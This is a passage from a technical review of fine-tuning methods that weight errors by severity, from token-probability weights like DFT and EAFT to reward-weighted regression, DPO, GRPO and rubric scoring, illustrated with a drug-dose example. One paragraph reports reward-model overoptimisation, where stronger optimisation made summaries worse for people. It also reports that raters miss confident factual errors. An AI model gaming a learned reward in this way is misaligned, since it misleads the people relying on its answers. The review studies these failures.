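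All the trained models also described less of what was in the picture. Coverage fell from 51.70 to about 50, and on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, the models in the comparison missed slightly more objects than before training. Xiao and colleagues' weighted model also lost coverage, falling from 51.0 to 47.3. Part of the fall in hallucinations may therefore come from saying less. Omissions can be serious too, as in the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, but the severity scores in these DPO losses measure only what an answer wrongly includes, so omitting even the most important object in the picture scores zero.

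## Can a model's own probabilities show which tokens matter?

Severity grades are expensive, and all the studies above needed a translator, a doctor or a second AI model to supply them. Many researchers have looked for weights that don't require grading. A language model already computes a probability for every token at every position, and a program can turn these probabilities into weights. The weights are meant to pick out the tokens worth learning from. These may not be the tokens where a mistake does harm, since a wrong dose and an odd adjective can be equally improbable.

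### Skipping what a model can't learn

*Selective Language Modeling*, the method in *Rho-1* (2024), uses a second model for comparison. Developers train this comparison model on a high-quality corpus for the task, then compute for each token in their main corpus

excess loss = log loss of the main model − log loss of the comparison model

and train the main model only on the tokens with the highest excess loss. A high value means that the main model finds a token hard but the comparison model finds it easy, so there is probably something there to learn. *ssToken* (2025) explains the reasoning by how losses change as training continues. Some tokens have a low loss throughout, so the model gains little from more practice on them. Others keep a high loss or get worse, which suggests that they are noise or too difficult. The method favours tokens whose loss starts high and can come down.

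Suppose a leaflet says "The dose is 5 mg, not 50", and the main model gives "5" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. If the comparison model gives it 0.5, its loss is 0.7 and the excess loss is 3.9, so the digit probably stays in training. But if the comparison model has never seen this drug and also gives "5" a probability of 0.01, the excess loss is zero and the digit is dropped. Rare doses resemble the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied, because no pattern predicts them. Developers can address this by adding drug leaflets to the comparison model's corpus, but they are then using their own judgment about what matters, which the probabilities alone don't provide.

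### Weights for fine-tuning

More recent methods for fine-tuning mostly use the probabilities of the model itself. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the fact that log loss amounts to a reward of 1/p for the reference token, where p is its current probability. This reward is enormous for improbable tokens, which they think makes training unstable and leads models to memorize odd examples. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying the loss by p:

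DFT loss = −p log p

Training treats the first p as a fixed weight, so each update follows the gradient of p instead of log p. Minimum risk training would do the same if every wrong token had a cost of 1. DFT therefore trains on expected cost, but with the same cost for every wrong token.

DFT also changes the ideal model. If writers call a drug "unsafe" 60% of the time and "dangerous" 40%, the ideal DFT model always writes "unsafe". This is useful when the minority is wrong, because the ideal model never calls a dangerous drug safe if only 5% of writers do. But if most of the training text repeats an outdated dose, the ideal model gives the corrected dose zero probability.

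*ProFit* (2026) uses a simpler rule. A token has a weight of 1 if its probability is above a threshold and 0 if it is below.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (EAFT), point out that a reference token can be improbable for two reasons. The model may be unsure what comes next, or it may be nearly certain of a different token. They call the second case a confident conflict. Entropy separates the two. It is the sum of −p log p over the possible tokens, and it is 0 when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The weight is

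EAFT weight = entropy of the 20 most likely tokens / log 20

This is a context weight, because it doesn't depend on which token follows. In principle it leaves the ideal model unchanged, but a model that starts out giving the wrong token nearly all the probability will learn the right one very slowly.

In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) found a different problem with weights that change during training. Under DFT, a probable token gets a large weight, which makes it more probable and raises its weight again. When they trained a model on medical questions, the tokens that were most probable at the start soon approached a probability of 1, while the least probable fell towards 0. They therefore compute the weights from a copy of the model frozen before fine-tuning. PriFT-prob uses the copy's probability for the reference token as the weight. PriFT-mass adds up the copy's probabilities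 for all tokens that are no more probable than the reference token, including the reference token itself, and keeps the reference token if the total is at least 0.5, so the copy's most probable token is always kept, even if its probability is small.

### The function word and the digit

In "The dose is 5 mg, not 50", suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.90 and "was" 0.10. It gives the correct "5" a probability of 0.01, and the table covers two cases. If the model is unsure, it spreads the remaining 0.99 evenly over 19 other doses. If it is confidently wrong, it gives "50" a probability of 0.98 and "10" 0.01. The push on the correct token's score is the token's weight times (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave that token.

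| Method | Push on "is" | Push on "5", model unsure | Push on "5", model expects "50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DFT, or PriFT-prob at the first step | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ProFit, with a threshold between 0.01 and 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| EAFT | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| PriFT-mass | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

DFT gives the function word "is" a weight of 0.90 and the digit a weight of 0.01. So DFT pushes "is" about nine times as hard as the digit, whereas ordinary fine-tuning pushes the digit about ten times as hard as "is". ProFit and PriFT-mass give the digit no weight, though PriFT-mass would have kept it if all 20 doses had been equally likely.

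EAFT does better with the unsure model, since it trains on the digit almost as hard as ordinary fine-tuning does. But when the model is confident that the dose is 50 mg, EAFT reduces the push toward the correct digit by 96%. This case is more dangerous because someone who asks that model for the dose will nearly always get ten times the right amount, with no sign of doubt. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT hinders the correction of outdated facts and can preserve a model's confident errors.

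A model may give a reference token a low probability because the token is a typo, an unusual choice of words or part of a fact the model doesn't know. The probability alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a rule based on it that keeps the model from learning typos also keeps it from learning new facts.

### Where these methods help

There are still good reasons to use a model's own probabilities. They need no labels and little extra computation, and strange examples do have too much influence on ordinary fine-tuning. The improbable tokens may also be mostly unimportant. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens to which their trained model gave the lowest probabilities were generally words and punctuation such as "the", "let" and commas, which a writer could often change without changing the meaning.

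DFT improved mathematics scores much more than ordinary fine-tuning did. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 problems with worked solutions, its average score on five benchmarks rose from 21.25% to 23.62% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 37.15% with DFT. In a test of programming in several languages, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 57.62% after ordinary fine-tuning and 62.30% after DFT.

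EAFT's main benefit is that the model forgets less. After ordinary fine-tuning on medical reasoning, a small Qwen3 model's average on three general benchmarks fell from 86.1 to 81.3, but with EAFT it fell only to 84.5. Both versions did about equally well on medical exam questions (73.6 and 73.7). When Diao and colleagues trained a related model to use software tools, its general average fell by 6.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 3.6 with EAFT, though the EAFT version scored 0.6 points lower on the tool test. A model that forgets less should also lose fewer of the true facts it already knows, which could prevent some harmful errors.

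However, part of DFT's advantage in mathematics may come from sharper probabilities. The benchmarks score answers sampled at a temperature of 1, so a model often gives something other than its best guess. A method that makes the best guess more probable will raise the score even if the model has learned nothing new, and greedy decoding might achieve some of the same gain without changing the training. Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They sampled 16 answers to each mathematics problem and counted how many were right on average, and how many problems the model solved at least once. For the last column of the table, they ran a separate test in which they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 100,000 medical questions.

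| Training | Mathematics, average | Mathematics, solved at least once | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.95% | 64.12% | 31.38% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.54% | 55.52% | 33.52% |
| DFT | 35.89% | 53.86% | 31.59% |
| EAFT | 23.06% | 56.75% | 31.27% |
| PriFT-prob | 39.65% | 68.62% | 38.11% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.67% | 69.60% | 42.03% |

DFT made the model answer correctly much more often, but on a narrower range of problems than it could solve before any fine-tuning. In Wang and colleagues' code tests, which used greedy decoding, DFT did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning (42.19% against 43.86% for a Qwen3 model). The tasks differ, so this is only a hint. PriFT kept the gains in mathematics without narrowing the range, and its probability-based version scored 55.25% on the same code tests.

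### When the model has to learn facts

Nearly all of these tests use mathematics and code, where the models already have much of the relevant knowledge and need to use it more reliably. Factual questions are a better test of the problem with the digit. Wu and colleagues tried DFT on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Accuracy was 31.24% before training, 36.62% after ordinary fine-tuning and 30.14% after DFT. They conclude that DFT tends to reinforce what a model already predicts, and they recommend ordinary fine-tuning for teaching new facts.

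On the medical questions in the table, DFT and EAFT both did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. PriFT did much better, even though it also weakens or skips improbable tokens, so this kind of weighting doesn't always prevent a model from learning medicine. But the questions are multiple-choice, with the right answer among the options, so a model can do well on them and still fail to recall a rare dose.

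In a smaller experiment, the same researchers trained on 10,000 medical questions. Training on only the half of the tokens that the frozen model rated least probable gave an average score of 35.68%, compared with 33.37% for all the tokens and 30.59% for the most probable half. *ProFit* reports the opposite for 2,000 general instructions selected for quality. Models trained only on improbable tokens did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, and models that skipped those tokens did better, in all the tests and across several model families. Whether improbable tokens carry useful knowledge or noise seems to depend on the data, so developers can't expect one probability threshold to work everywhere.

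### Extra training on the final answer

Training can also weight tokens by their position. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning may run to hundreds of tokens and the answer to only a few. In December 2025, Shi, Kou and colleagues proposed training in two stages in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on both the reasoning and the answer, with tags to separate them. In the second, the model still reads the reasoning, but only the answer tokens count towards the loss.

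The tests used two sets of mathematics problems, one of science questions and one of mixed reasoning tasks. The score weighted accuracy at 70% and correct use of the expected format at 30%. Qwen3-8B scored 0.767 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.844 after both stages, while Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.759 to 0.805. Part of the gain for Qwen3-8B came from the tags, since one stage of ordinary training with tags gave 0.802. Skipping the first stage lowered the larger models' scores. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.502 when trained on answers alone, largely because its outputs often lost the required format.

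This is closer to a cost function than the probability rules are, because it reflects a human decision that the answer matters more than the working. It would give the improbable "5" full weight if the dose were the final answer. But it treats all wrong answers alike. It also works only when the important part is in a known place, and a dangerous sentence could be anywhere in a page of medical advice.

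### Correcting the model afterwards

Li and colleagues put DFT, ProFit and EAFT into one framework, as methods that can strengthen or weaken an update but never reverse it. Their alternative, SCALE, leaves ordinary fine-tuning alone and adds the small gates that correct the model afterwards. In each layer of the network that fine-tuning changed, the output becomes

output = W h + λ Δ h

where h is the layer's input, W is the original set of parameters and Δ is the change from fine-tuning. The gates set λ for each token, with 1 keeping the change as it is and a negative value reversing it. Their training has the sole aim of lowering the entropy of the model's predictions.

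SCALE averaged 37.84%, 43.60% and 36.57% on mathematics with three Qwen models, compared with 15.47%, 21.93% and 20.00% for the fine-tuned models without gates. For the smallest model, blocking reversals (negative values of λ) lowered the average from 37.05% to 20.10%. On code, SCALE clearly beat every other method for two models and matched the best one for the third (34.72% against 34.71%).

These figures are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues tried 42 ranges for λ on the same benchmarks and reported the best results. They also trained the smallest model three times with a fixed range and got an average of 37.83%, against 32.31% for DFT. That shows the result is repeatable, though they used the range that had already done best for this model. When they trained the same gates with log loss instead of entropy, the average was only 16.17%. So nearly all of the gain depends on making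 the model more certain, which again helps most when it already favours the right answer.

Li and colleagues show the danger themselves in a simplified model with one right and one wrong answer. Lowering entropy strengthens helpful changes if the right answer is already more probable, and harmful changes if it is not. If a model gives "50" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, the quickest way to lower its entropy is to raise the probability of "50", the overdose.

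### Surprise is not severity

None of these rules depends on what a sentence is about. If the leaflet's sentence were replaced with "The prize is 5 euros, not 50" and the model gave the corresponding tokens the same probabilities, every probability rule would give them the same weights, even though a mistake in the leaflet could poison a patient and a mistake about the prize would only disappoint a winner. The weights can therefore track harm only if harmful errors happen to fall on tokens with a particular kind of probability.

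A model's own probabilities could show which tokens matter, but none of these studies measured whether they do. The studies measure correct answers, working programs or general abilities retained, and an arithmetic answer that is slightly wrong counts the same as one that is far off. Researchers could test the idea fairly easily by running a language model over translations in which professionals have marked errors on the MQM scale, then comparing the model's probabilities and entropy for the words in major and minor errors.

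The limited evidence gives little reason to expect a close match between a model's probabilities and the tokens that matter. In the mathematics data Diao and colleagues examined, the high-entropy tokens were mostly abstract verbs, general nouns and words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "depends". The confident conflicts were largely names, rare technical terms and noise. Both a drug name and a misspelling would fit well in this second group, which EAFT suppresses.

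Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) are enthusiastic about weighting tokens in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, but give a similar warning. They argue that signals from inside a model are easy to obtain but can reflect confidence rather than correctness, and so reinforce a confident falsehood. Outside signals, such as labels for which statements are factual, avoid this circularity but take more work to collect. A compromise would be to use the model's probabilities to filter out noise, but exempt numbers, drug names and negations. This would still need a list from outside the model, and a crude list would protect many words that don't matter, as the benchmark full of unimportant negations showed.

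## Could a weighted loss replace preference fine-tuning?

Preference fine-tuning is the usual way to give a model a signal from outside, but it takes thousands of human comparisons and often reinforcement learning. A weighted loss would be much simpler. In theory, it can produce the same model, provided developers know how serious each error is and apply the weights to the model's own outputs.

### The same ideal model

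For a given prompt, the reinforcement learning stage looks for the model q with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(q, p)

Here p is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty for diverging from it. KL(q, p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs y drawn from q. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

If r(y) is the reward for output y, the whole expression is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of

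r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) = β log( p(y) e^(r(y)/β) / q(y) )

Let q* be the ideal model from which DPO is derived, with each p(y) multiplied by e^(r(y)/β) and divided by the total, Z. Substituting it gives

average reward − β × KL(q, p) = β log Z − β × KL(q, q*)

Only the last term depends on q, and the expression is highest when q equals q*.

Weighting the log loss on each outcome by w changes the ideal model from p to one proportional to w × p. If developers sample outputs from the starting model and weight the log loss on each output y by e^(r(y)/β), the ideal model is therefore also q*. Researchers call this reward-weighted regression (RWR). It needs only samples and a score for each, without comparisons or reinforcement learning.

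Suppose a model translates the leaflet accurately 70% of the time, makes a minor error 25% of the time, and reverses the instruction 5% of the time. The penalties for these outcomes are 0, 1 and 5, and the reward is the negative of the penalty.

| Translation | Starting model | Weight, β = 5 | Ideal model, β = 5 | Weight, β = 1 | Ideal model, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.70 | 1 | 0.758 | 1 | 0.884 |
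| Minor slip | 0.25 | 0.819 | 0.222 | 0.368 | 0.116 |
| Reversed instruction | 0.05 | 0.368 | 0.020 | 0.0067 | 0.0004 |

With β at 5, reversed instructions fall from one translation in 20 to one in 50. With β at 1, they fall to about one in 2,350. The weight given to a translation shrinks exponentially as its cost rises, so when β is 1, a reversal with five times the cost of a slip gets about 1/55 of the slip's weight. Doubling every cost has the same effect as halving β, so developers must choose the costs and β together.

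In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for learning from comparisons. If the reward model and the language model can express the same set of reward functions, and training finds the exact optimum, then learning a reward model and running reinforcement learning against it gives the same result as maximum likelihood directly on the comparisons.

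### Why practice differs from the ideal

The equivalence requires samples from the model itself, but most weighted losses use human references, which rarely contain the errors a model makes. A fixed set of the model's own outputs is better, though it may still miss rare errors, as the samples in MBR decoding can.

An error missing from the training data can still become more probable, because a network generalizes from the sentences it trains on instead of just raising their probabilities and lowering all others. "Never take these tablets with milk" and "Always take these tablets with milk" differ by one word, so training on the first can make the second more probable too. A positive weight cannot directly counteract this. Even when the "Always" sentence is in the data, a weight of 0.0067 still pushes its probability up, though very weakly.

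Using only positive weights avoids the runaway training that negative weights can cause, but it also limits how much the model can improve. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that the model stays close to whatever produced its training data, so developers eventually have to draw new samples to improve it further.

Large differences in weight also waste data. The effective sample size, a common measure of this waste, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the leaflet with β at 1, 100 samples count as about 86 equally weighted ones. But costs add up over a long answer, so the weights can vary much more. If the total costs of page-long answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the effective share of the samples is e^(−9), or about one in 8,100. Nearly all of the training would then depend on the few answers with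 the lowest costs.

Working in rounds helps a great deal. Five rounds with β at 5, each on fresh samples from the latest model, have the same ideal result as one round with β at 1, because the five exponential weights multiply. The effective share in each round is about 70%. This makes the method practical, but it means giving up the fixed dataset and some of the simplicity that made the method attractive.

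### Spreading out or committing

Reinforcement learning and weighted log loss share an ideal model, q*, but measure the trained model q's distance from it differently. Reinforcement learning lowers KL(q, q*), an average over the trained model's own outputs, while weighted log loss lowers KL(q*, q), an average over the ideal model's outputs. This difference matters when the trained model can't match the ideal.

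Suppose "Never take these tablets with milk" and "Do not take these tablets with milk" are equally good, and a sentence that reverses their meaning has a cost of 10. A small model has only two possible settings. The first, where it starts, gives the good sentences 45% each and the reversal 10%. The second gives the good sentences 97.9% and 2%, and the reversal 0.1%. When β is 1, the ideal model splits its probability almost evenly between the good sentences. The weighted log loss is 0.80 nats for the first setting and 1.97 for the second, because the second gives one of the good sentences only 2%. Training on this loss would therefore keep the first setting, even though it misleads one reader in ten and the second would mislead one in a thousand.

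Under reinforcement learning, the total of expected cost and penalty is 1.00 for the first setting and 0.70 for the second, so training would choose the second, which has less varied wording but one-hundredth as many dangerous sentences. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call objectives like the weighted loss mode-covering and those like reinforcement learning mode-seeking. They prove that log losses with non-negative weights on fixed data are mode-covering. If the weighted loss uses fresh samples from the current model, it becomes mode-seeking too.

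### When positive weights are enough

Tajwar and colleagues also tested when the difference matters. They sorted training methods by whether they sample from the current model and whether they lower the probability of bad answers. RWR on fixed data does neither. DPO on fixed data lowers the probability of bad answers but doesn't sample from the current model. Policy gradient methods do both.

Their clearest tests used artificial goals for answer length. When the goal was the shortest possible answer, which the starting model rarely wrote, DPO did much better than RWR or ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. When the goal was close to the starting model's usual length, all the methods did about equally well. On two collections of general instructions, where a separate reward model judged the answers, DPO again improved the models more than fine-tuning on preferred answers did.

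This suggests that a weighted loss may be enough for the leaflet, because the model already translates it correctly 70% of the time and only has to do so more often. It looks less promising for teaching a model to admit that it doesn't know someone's birthday, if the model almost never does so now.

In both models that Tajwar and colleagues examined, fine-tuning on preferred answers alone raised the probability of the rejected answers too. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers, which shifted probability to answers outside the dataset. Nobody has graded those answers, and they may be better or worse than the rejected ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model and pairs that differed more in meaning, DPO raised the probability of the preferred answers and lowered that of the rejected ones, as intended.

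Fresh samples helped both RWR and reinforcement learning. In the artificial tests, the best results came from combining fresh samples with a loss that pushes down worse answers. This meant sampling answers from the current model, ranking them with a reward model and running DPO on the resulting pairs. Pushing answers down helps only with information about which ones are bad. Swamy and colleagues show that if training raises the probability of human demonstrations and lowers that of the model's own samples indiscriminately, the lowering averages to zero in a linear version of the loss, leaving ordinary fine-tuning.

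### Why sampling helps at all

It is odd that fresh samples help when a reward model grades them, because the reward model learned only from the same fixed comparisons, and sampling can't add information about what people prefer.

Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO both on the original comparisons and on new pairs. For the new pairs, they sampled 25 summaries per post and had a reward model pick the best and worst. With otherwise identical settings, the new pairs gave a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by GPT-4o. The gap stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the comparisons. Sampling summaries for nearly three times as many posts made almost no difference.

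Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that do well under a simple judge. They also found that a much smaller reward model picked summaries about as well as a large one, which fits this explanation.

They tested the idea by removing the difference in difficulty between writing and judging. With two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, fresh samples raised the win rate by only about one point. They also tried scoring summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human reference the summary reproduces in order. A judge would need to know the reference for every post to apply this score, and anyone who knew the references could write them out. Fresh samples didn't help at all in that test. These results support the explanation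 but don't rule out others.

Some language model errors are easier to detect than to avoid, but others are not. Checking that a translation has the same dose as its source is far easier than translating, so scoring fresh samples should work well for such errors. But checking a stranger's birthday requires knowing the birthday, much as computing ROUGE-L requires a reference text. A judge that learned from the same limited data as the model would be little help with such facts, whichever loss developers used.

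### Weighting the text in pre-training

All these experiments begin after pre-training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, asked whether feedback should come in from the start. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with a program scoring every sentence or line of code. The three goals were to avoid offensive language, personal information and violations of a style guide for Python code. They compared ordinary likelihood training with five alternatives:

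- Filtering drops documents whose average score is below a threshold.
- Conditional training puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line. The model learns from all of the text, and developers put the "good" marker first when they want it to write.
- Unlikelihood training raises the probability of good passages and lowers that of each token in bad ones.
- RWR multiplies the log loss on each passage by e^(score/β).
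- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the score that the model expected at that point.

The two weighted losses made undesirable text only slightly rarer and clearly reduced the models' general ability. Unlikelihood training worked well against offensive language but not for the other two goals. Conditional training gave the best overall balance. It reduced the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and largely preserved general ability, although filtering and both weighted losses matched or beat it on a programming test.

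Conditional training probably did better because it makes use of the bad examples. A model learns little from an offensive sentence with a low weight, but if the sentence is marked instead, the model can learn what offensive sentences look like, along with any facts or grammar they contain, and keep them separate. The same method could mark reversed instructions or invented doses, with a third marker for severe errors, so severity grades wouldn't have to be converted into weights.

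Starting conditional training early also helped. For personal information, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 when conditional training was used throughout, 0.0018 when it covered only the second half, and 0.0023 for only the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a penalty, but left it out because they couldn't get it to match supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is therefore not automatically better, at least for small models and goals of this kind.

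None of these goals involved false statements. A program can usually detect an insult or a telephone number from the sentence alone, but it would need medical information to detect a wrong dose. The experiment is good evidence about how to use scores in pre-training, but it doesn't show that anyone could produce reliable scores for falsehoods across billions of tokens.

### Fine-tuning as a limited form of reinforcement learning

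Ordinary fine-tuning already weights examples crudely when people select them, since each example they keep counts as 1 and each one they discard counts as 0. Qin and Springenberg (2025) use this to connect supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data Is Reinforcement Learning*.

The expected reward of a model q equals the average reward over examples y from another model, μ, when each reward is multiplied by the ratio q(y)/μ(y). A positive number is never smaller than one plus its logarithm, so replacing each ratio with 1 + log(q(y)/μ(y)) gives a lower bound on the expected reward. Training can change this bound only through the log-probability that q assigns to the examples people kept, so fine-tuning on those examples raises the bound.

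The lower bound is exact when q and μ are the same, but it loosens as the model changes. If an answer has become five times as probable as it was under μ, the true factor is 5 and the substitute is 2.6. Qin and Springenberg correct for this by putting the ratio back as a weight on the log loss. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a version that weights each token by its current probability divided by its probability under a reference model, with the ratio kept between 0.2 and 1.8. The limits are needed because, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes, such ratios vary wildly when the two models differ a lot.

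Wu and colleagues, who developed DFT, object that this work does not show that the two kinds of training have exactly equivalent gradients. For error costs, a more important limitation is that the ratio only measures how far the model has already moved towards an example. Developers could replace the 0s and 1s with graded rewards, but they would need another source for the grades.

Two comparisons from 2026 tested supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning on false statements. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct or retract its own hallucinations. The supervised loss gave retractions 0.65 times the weight of corrections, the same factor as in the reinforcement learning reward. Supervised training improved on the original model but did worse than reinforcement learning. However, the paper evaluated only one supervised run, and supervised training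 was sensitive to settings, since a higher learning rate sometimes produced gibberish.

In *DEEPO*, Zhuang, Pan and colleagues (2026) got mixed results with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images and videos. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and rewards those that are correct and in the right format. The table gives scores on three hallucination tests, where higher is better.

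| Training | POPE | VideoHallucer | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 52.2 | 64.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.2 | 55.3 | 67.9 |
| GRPO | 83.7 | 52.0 | 68.6 |

GRPO was better on two of the tests, but supervised fine-tuning was clearly better on VideoHallucer, where GRPO didn't improve on the original model. Using supervised fine-tuning first and GRPO afterwards raised the first and last scores to 85.0 and 69.4, compared with 84.2 and 68.9 from running GRPO for longer. The two methods seem to work better together than either does alone, but neither comparison used severity costs.

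### Costs learned from comparisons

Every method so far takes the reward as given. Preference fine-tuning has the advantage of learning the reward from people's choices between outputs, so nobody has to put a number on each error. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 65,000 such comparisons of summaries and used them to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

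People rated these summaries better on every quality they judged, but the biggest improvement was in coverage (how much of the important information the summaries included) rather than accuracy. The larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, which explained about a third of the gap between the two models.

The study also doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of money than good references. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of work, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for the supervised model.

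Still, the reward model did learn something about serious errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person ended a relationship, for example, the larger reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. But the two summaries were otherwise the same. As with COMET and changed digits, a reward model can pass this kind of test and still choose a well-written summary with the roles reversed over a clumsy but accurate one. The reward model also favored longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the shorter version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

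Such biases grow as training optimizes the reward more strongly. With a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, higher rewards meant better summaries. As the researchers weakened the penalty, people's ratings stopped improving and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. A weighted loss based on the same scores would have the same problem at low values of β, because both methods have the same target, q*.

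### How often raters agree, and how much an error matters

Comparisons also measure how reliably people reject an error, which matches the harm it does only if raters notice the error and care about it. The difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the better one. Suppose 98% of raters prefer an accurate answer to one with a misspelling, because the misspelling is easy to see. The difference is log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. Now suppose only 70% prefer an accurate answer to one with a wrong dose, because the others don't notice the error. The difference is 0.85. The reward model would treat the misspelling as more than four times as bad as the wrong dose.

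In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found evidence that raters often don't notice factual errors. One group of people rated 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten kinds of error in them. The researchers calculated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while false statements and misrepresentations of the source had much smaller effects. Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), presumably because checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal.

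In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either confidently or cautiously, and carefully checked some of the answers themselves. Ordinary raters missed factual errors, especially in the confident answers. They also thought the cautious answers had more errors than normal ones, but the researchers' checks found fewer. The correlation between confident tone and overall rating was 0.68, though this doesn't show which causes the other, since better answers may also sound more confident.

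This makes preferences less reliable for reducing consequential falsehoods, because a confident false statement is more likely both to mislead readers and to get past the raters. In the leaflet example, if the learned reward deducts 1 point for a reversed instruction instead of the correct 5, the ideal model with β at 1 still reverses it 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.04% with the correct deduction. That is more than fifty times as often, with the same training method and data. The study's models date from 2023 or earlier and may differ in tone from current ones, but the difficulty of checking facts lies with the raters.

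### Feedback on parts of an answer

One remedy is to ask people to mark each error in an answer and its type. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argues that a single preference gives a model very little information about a long answer. It is also hard for people to choose between answers with different faults. For example, one may be irrelevant in places and the other wrong about a date. When people mark errors instead, they don't have to weigh these faults against each other, and developers can decide separately how much each type should count.

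Rubrics go further by letting experts set the points in advance. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for the replies and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. An AI model then checks which criteria a reply meets. In effect, a rubric is a cost function for one question. For the patient with chest tightness who asks whether to wait at home, a rubric might give 10 points for advice to get emergency help and −10 for advice to wait. Without a rubric, raters might prefer whichever answer sounded more reassuring.

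A rubric also fits the reader and the situation better than a fixed severity scale, because its author has seen the question. The total score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning or go into the exponential weight. But adding up points has the same problem as MQM: several small items can outweigh a dangerous one. A reply that advises waiting but meets four other criteria worth 3 points each would score 2, more than a reply that meets no criteria. A rubric also has no deduction for an invented drug interaction that its author didn't think of.

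### Where the correction lands

Even a perfectly accurate score for a whole answer doesn't show which words were right or wrong. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group and applies the result equally to every token. If a model describes a video correctly except for the number of people in it, training makes the correct words less likely along with the wrong number.

Zhuang and colleagues measured how much of the correction this misdirects. Two annotators marked the hallucinated words in 600 failed answers, and a third settled disagreements. Only 6.4% of the tokens were wrong on one test and 7.1% on the other. The researchers' method gives more weight to tokens the model is confident about, which raised the average weight on wrong tokens to about 1.8 times the average on the rest. Even so, about 88% of the total weight fell on tokens that weren't errors. The imbalance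 is worse in actual training, because tokens the model is confident about also have smaller gradients. Based on average update sizes, the researchers' method directed only about 7% to 9% of the total update at errors.

Weights that depend on the location of errors could change this a lot. To put half of the total weight on the errors, developers would have to weight each wrong token 13 to 15 times as heavily as the others. They could then divide that half among the errors according to severity, so that a wrong casualty count got more weight than a wrong shirt colour. Training with Annotations takes a similar approach in translation.

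Penalizing wrong answers by severity would also help with a weakness in GRPO. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all get the same reward, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that question. Zhuang and colleagues found that this happened to 12% of groups on the questions where the model's answers varied least in meaning, and to 63% on those where they varied most. The wrong answers in a group are rarely equally bad, so penalizing them by severity would give them different rewards and the model could still learn from them, as in the leaflet example for MRT.

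Both improvements depend on finding the errors, which required trained annotators in this study. Developers would need an automatic detector to find errors in millions of training samples, and even xCOMET often marks different errors than human annotators do. Putting a weight of 15 on the wrong word would do more harm than spreading the correction evenly.

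## Do weighted objectives reduce consequential falsehoods?

Correcting the wrong word helps only if the model has something better to replace it with, which depends on why the model produced the falsehood.

### Why a model outputs something false

A model may give a false answer because it never learned the fact, because it learned the fact but output something else, or because its training rewarded guessing over saying "I don't know". These causes can overlap, since a model usually guesses because it lacks the fact.

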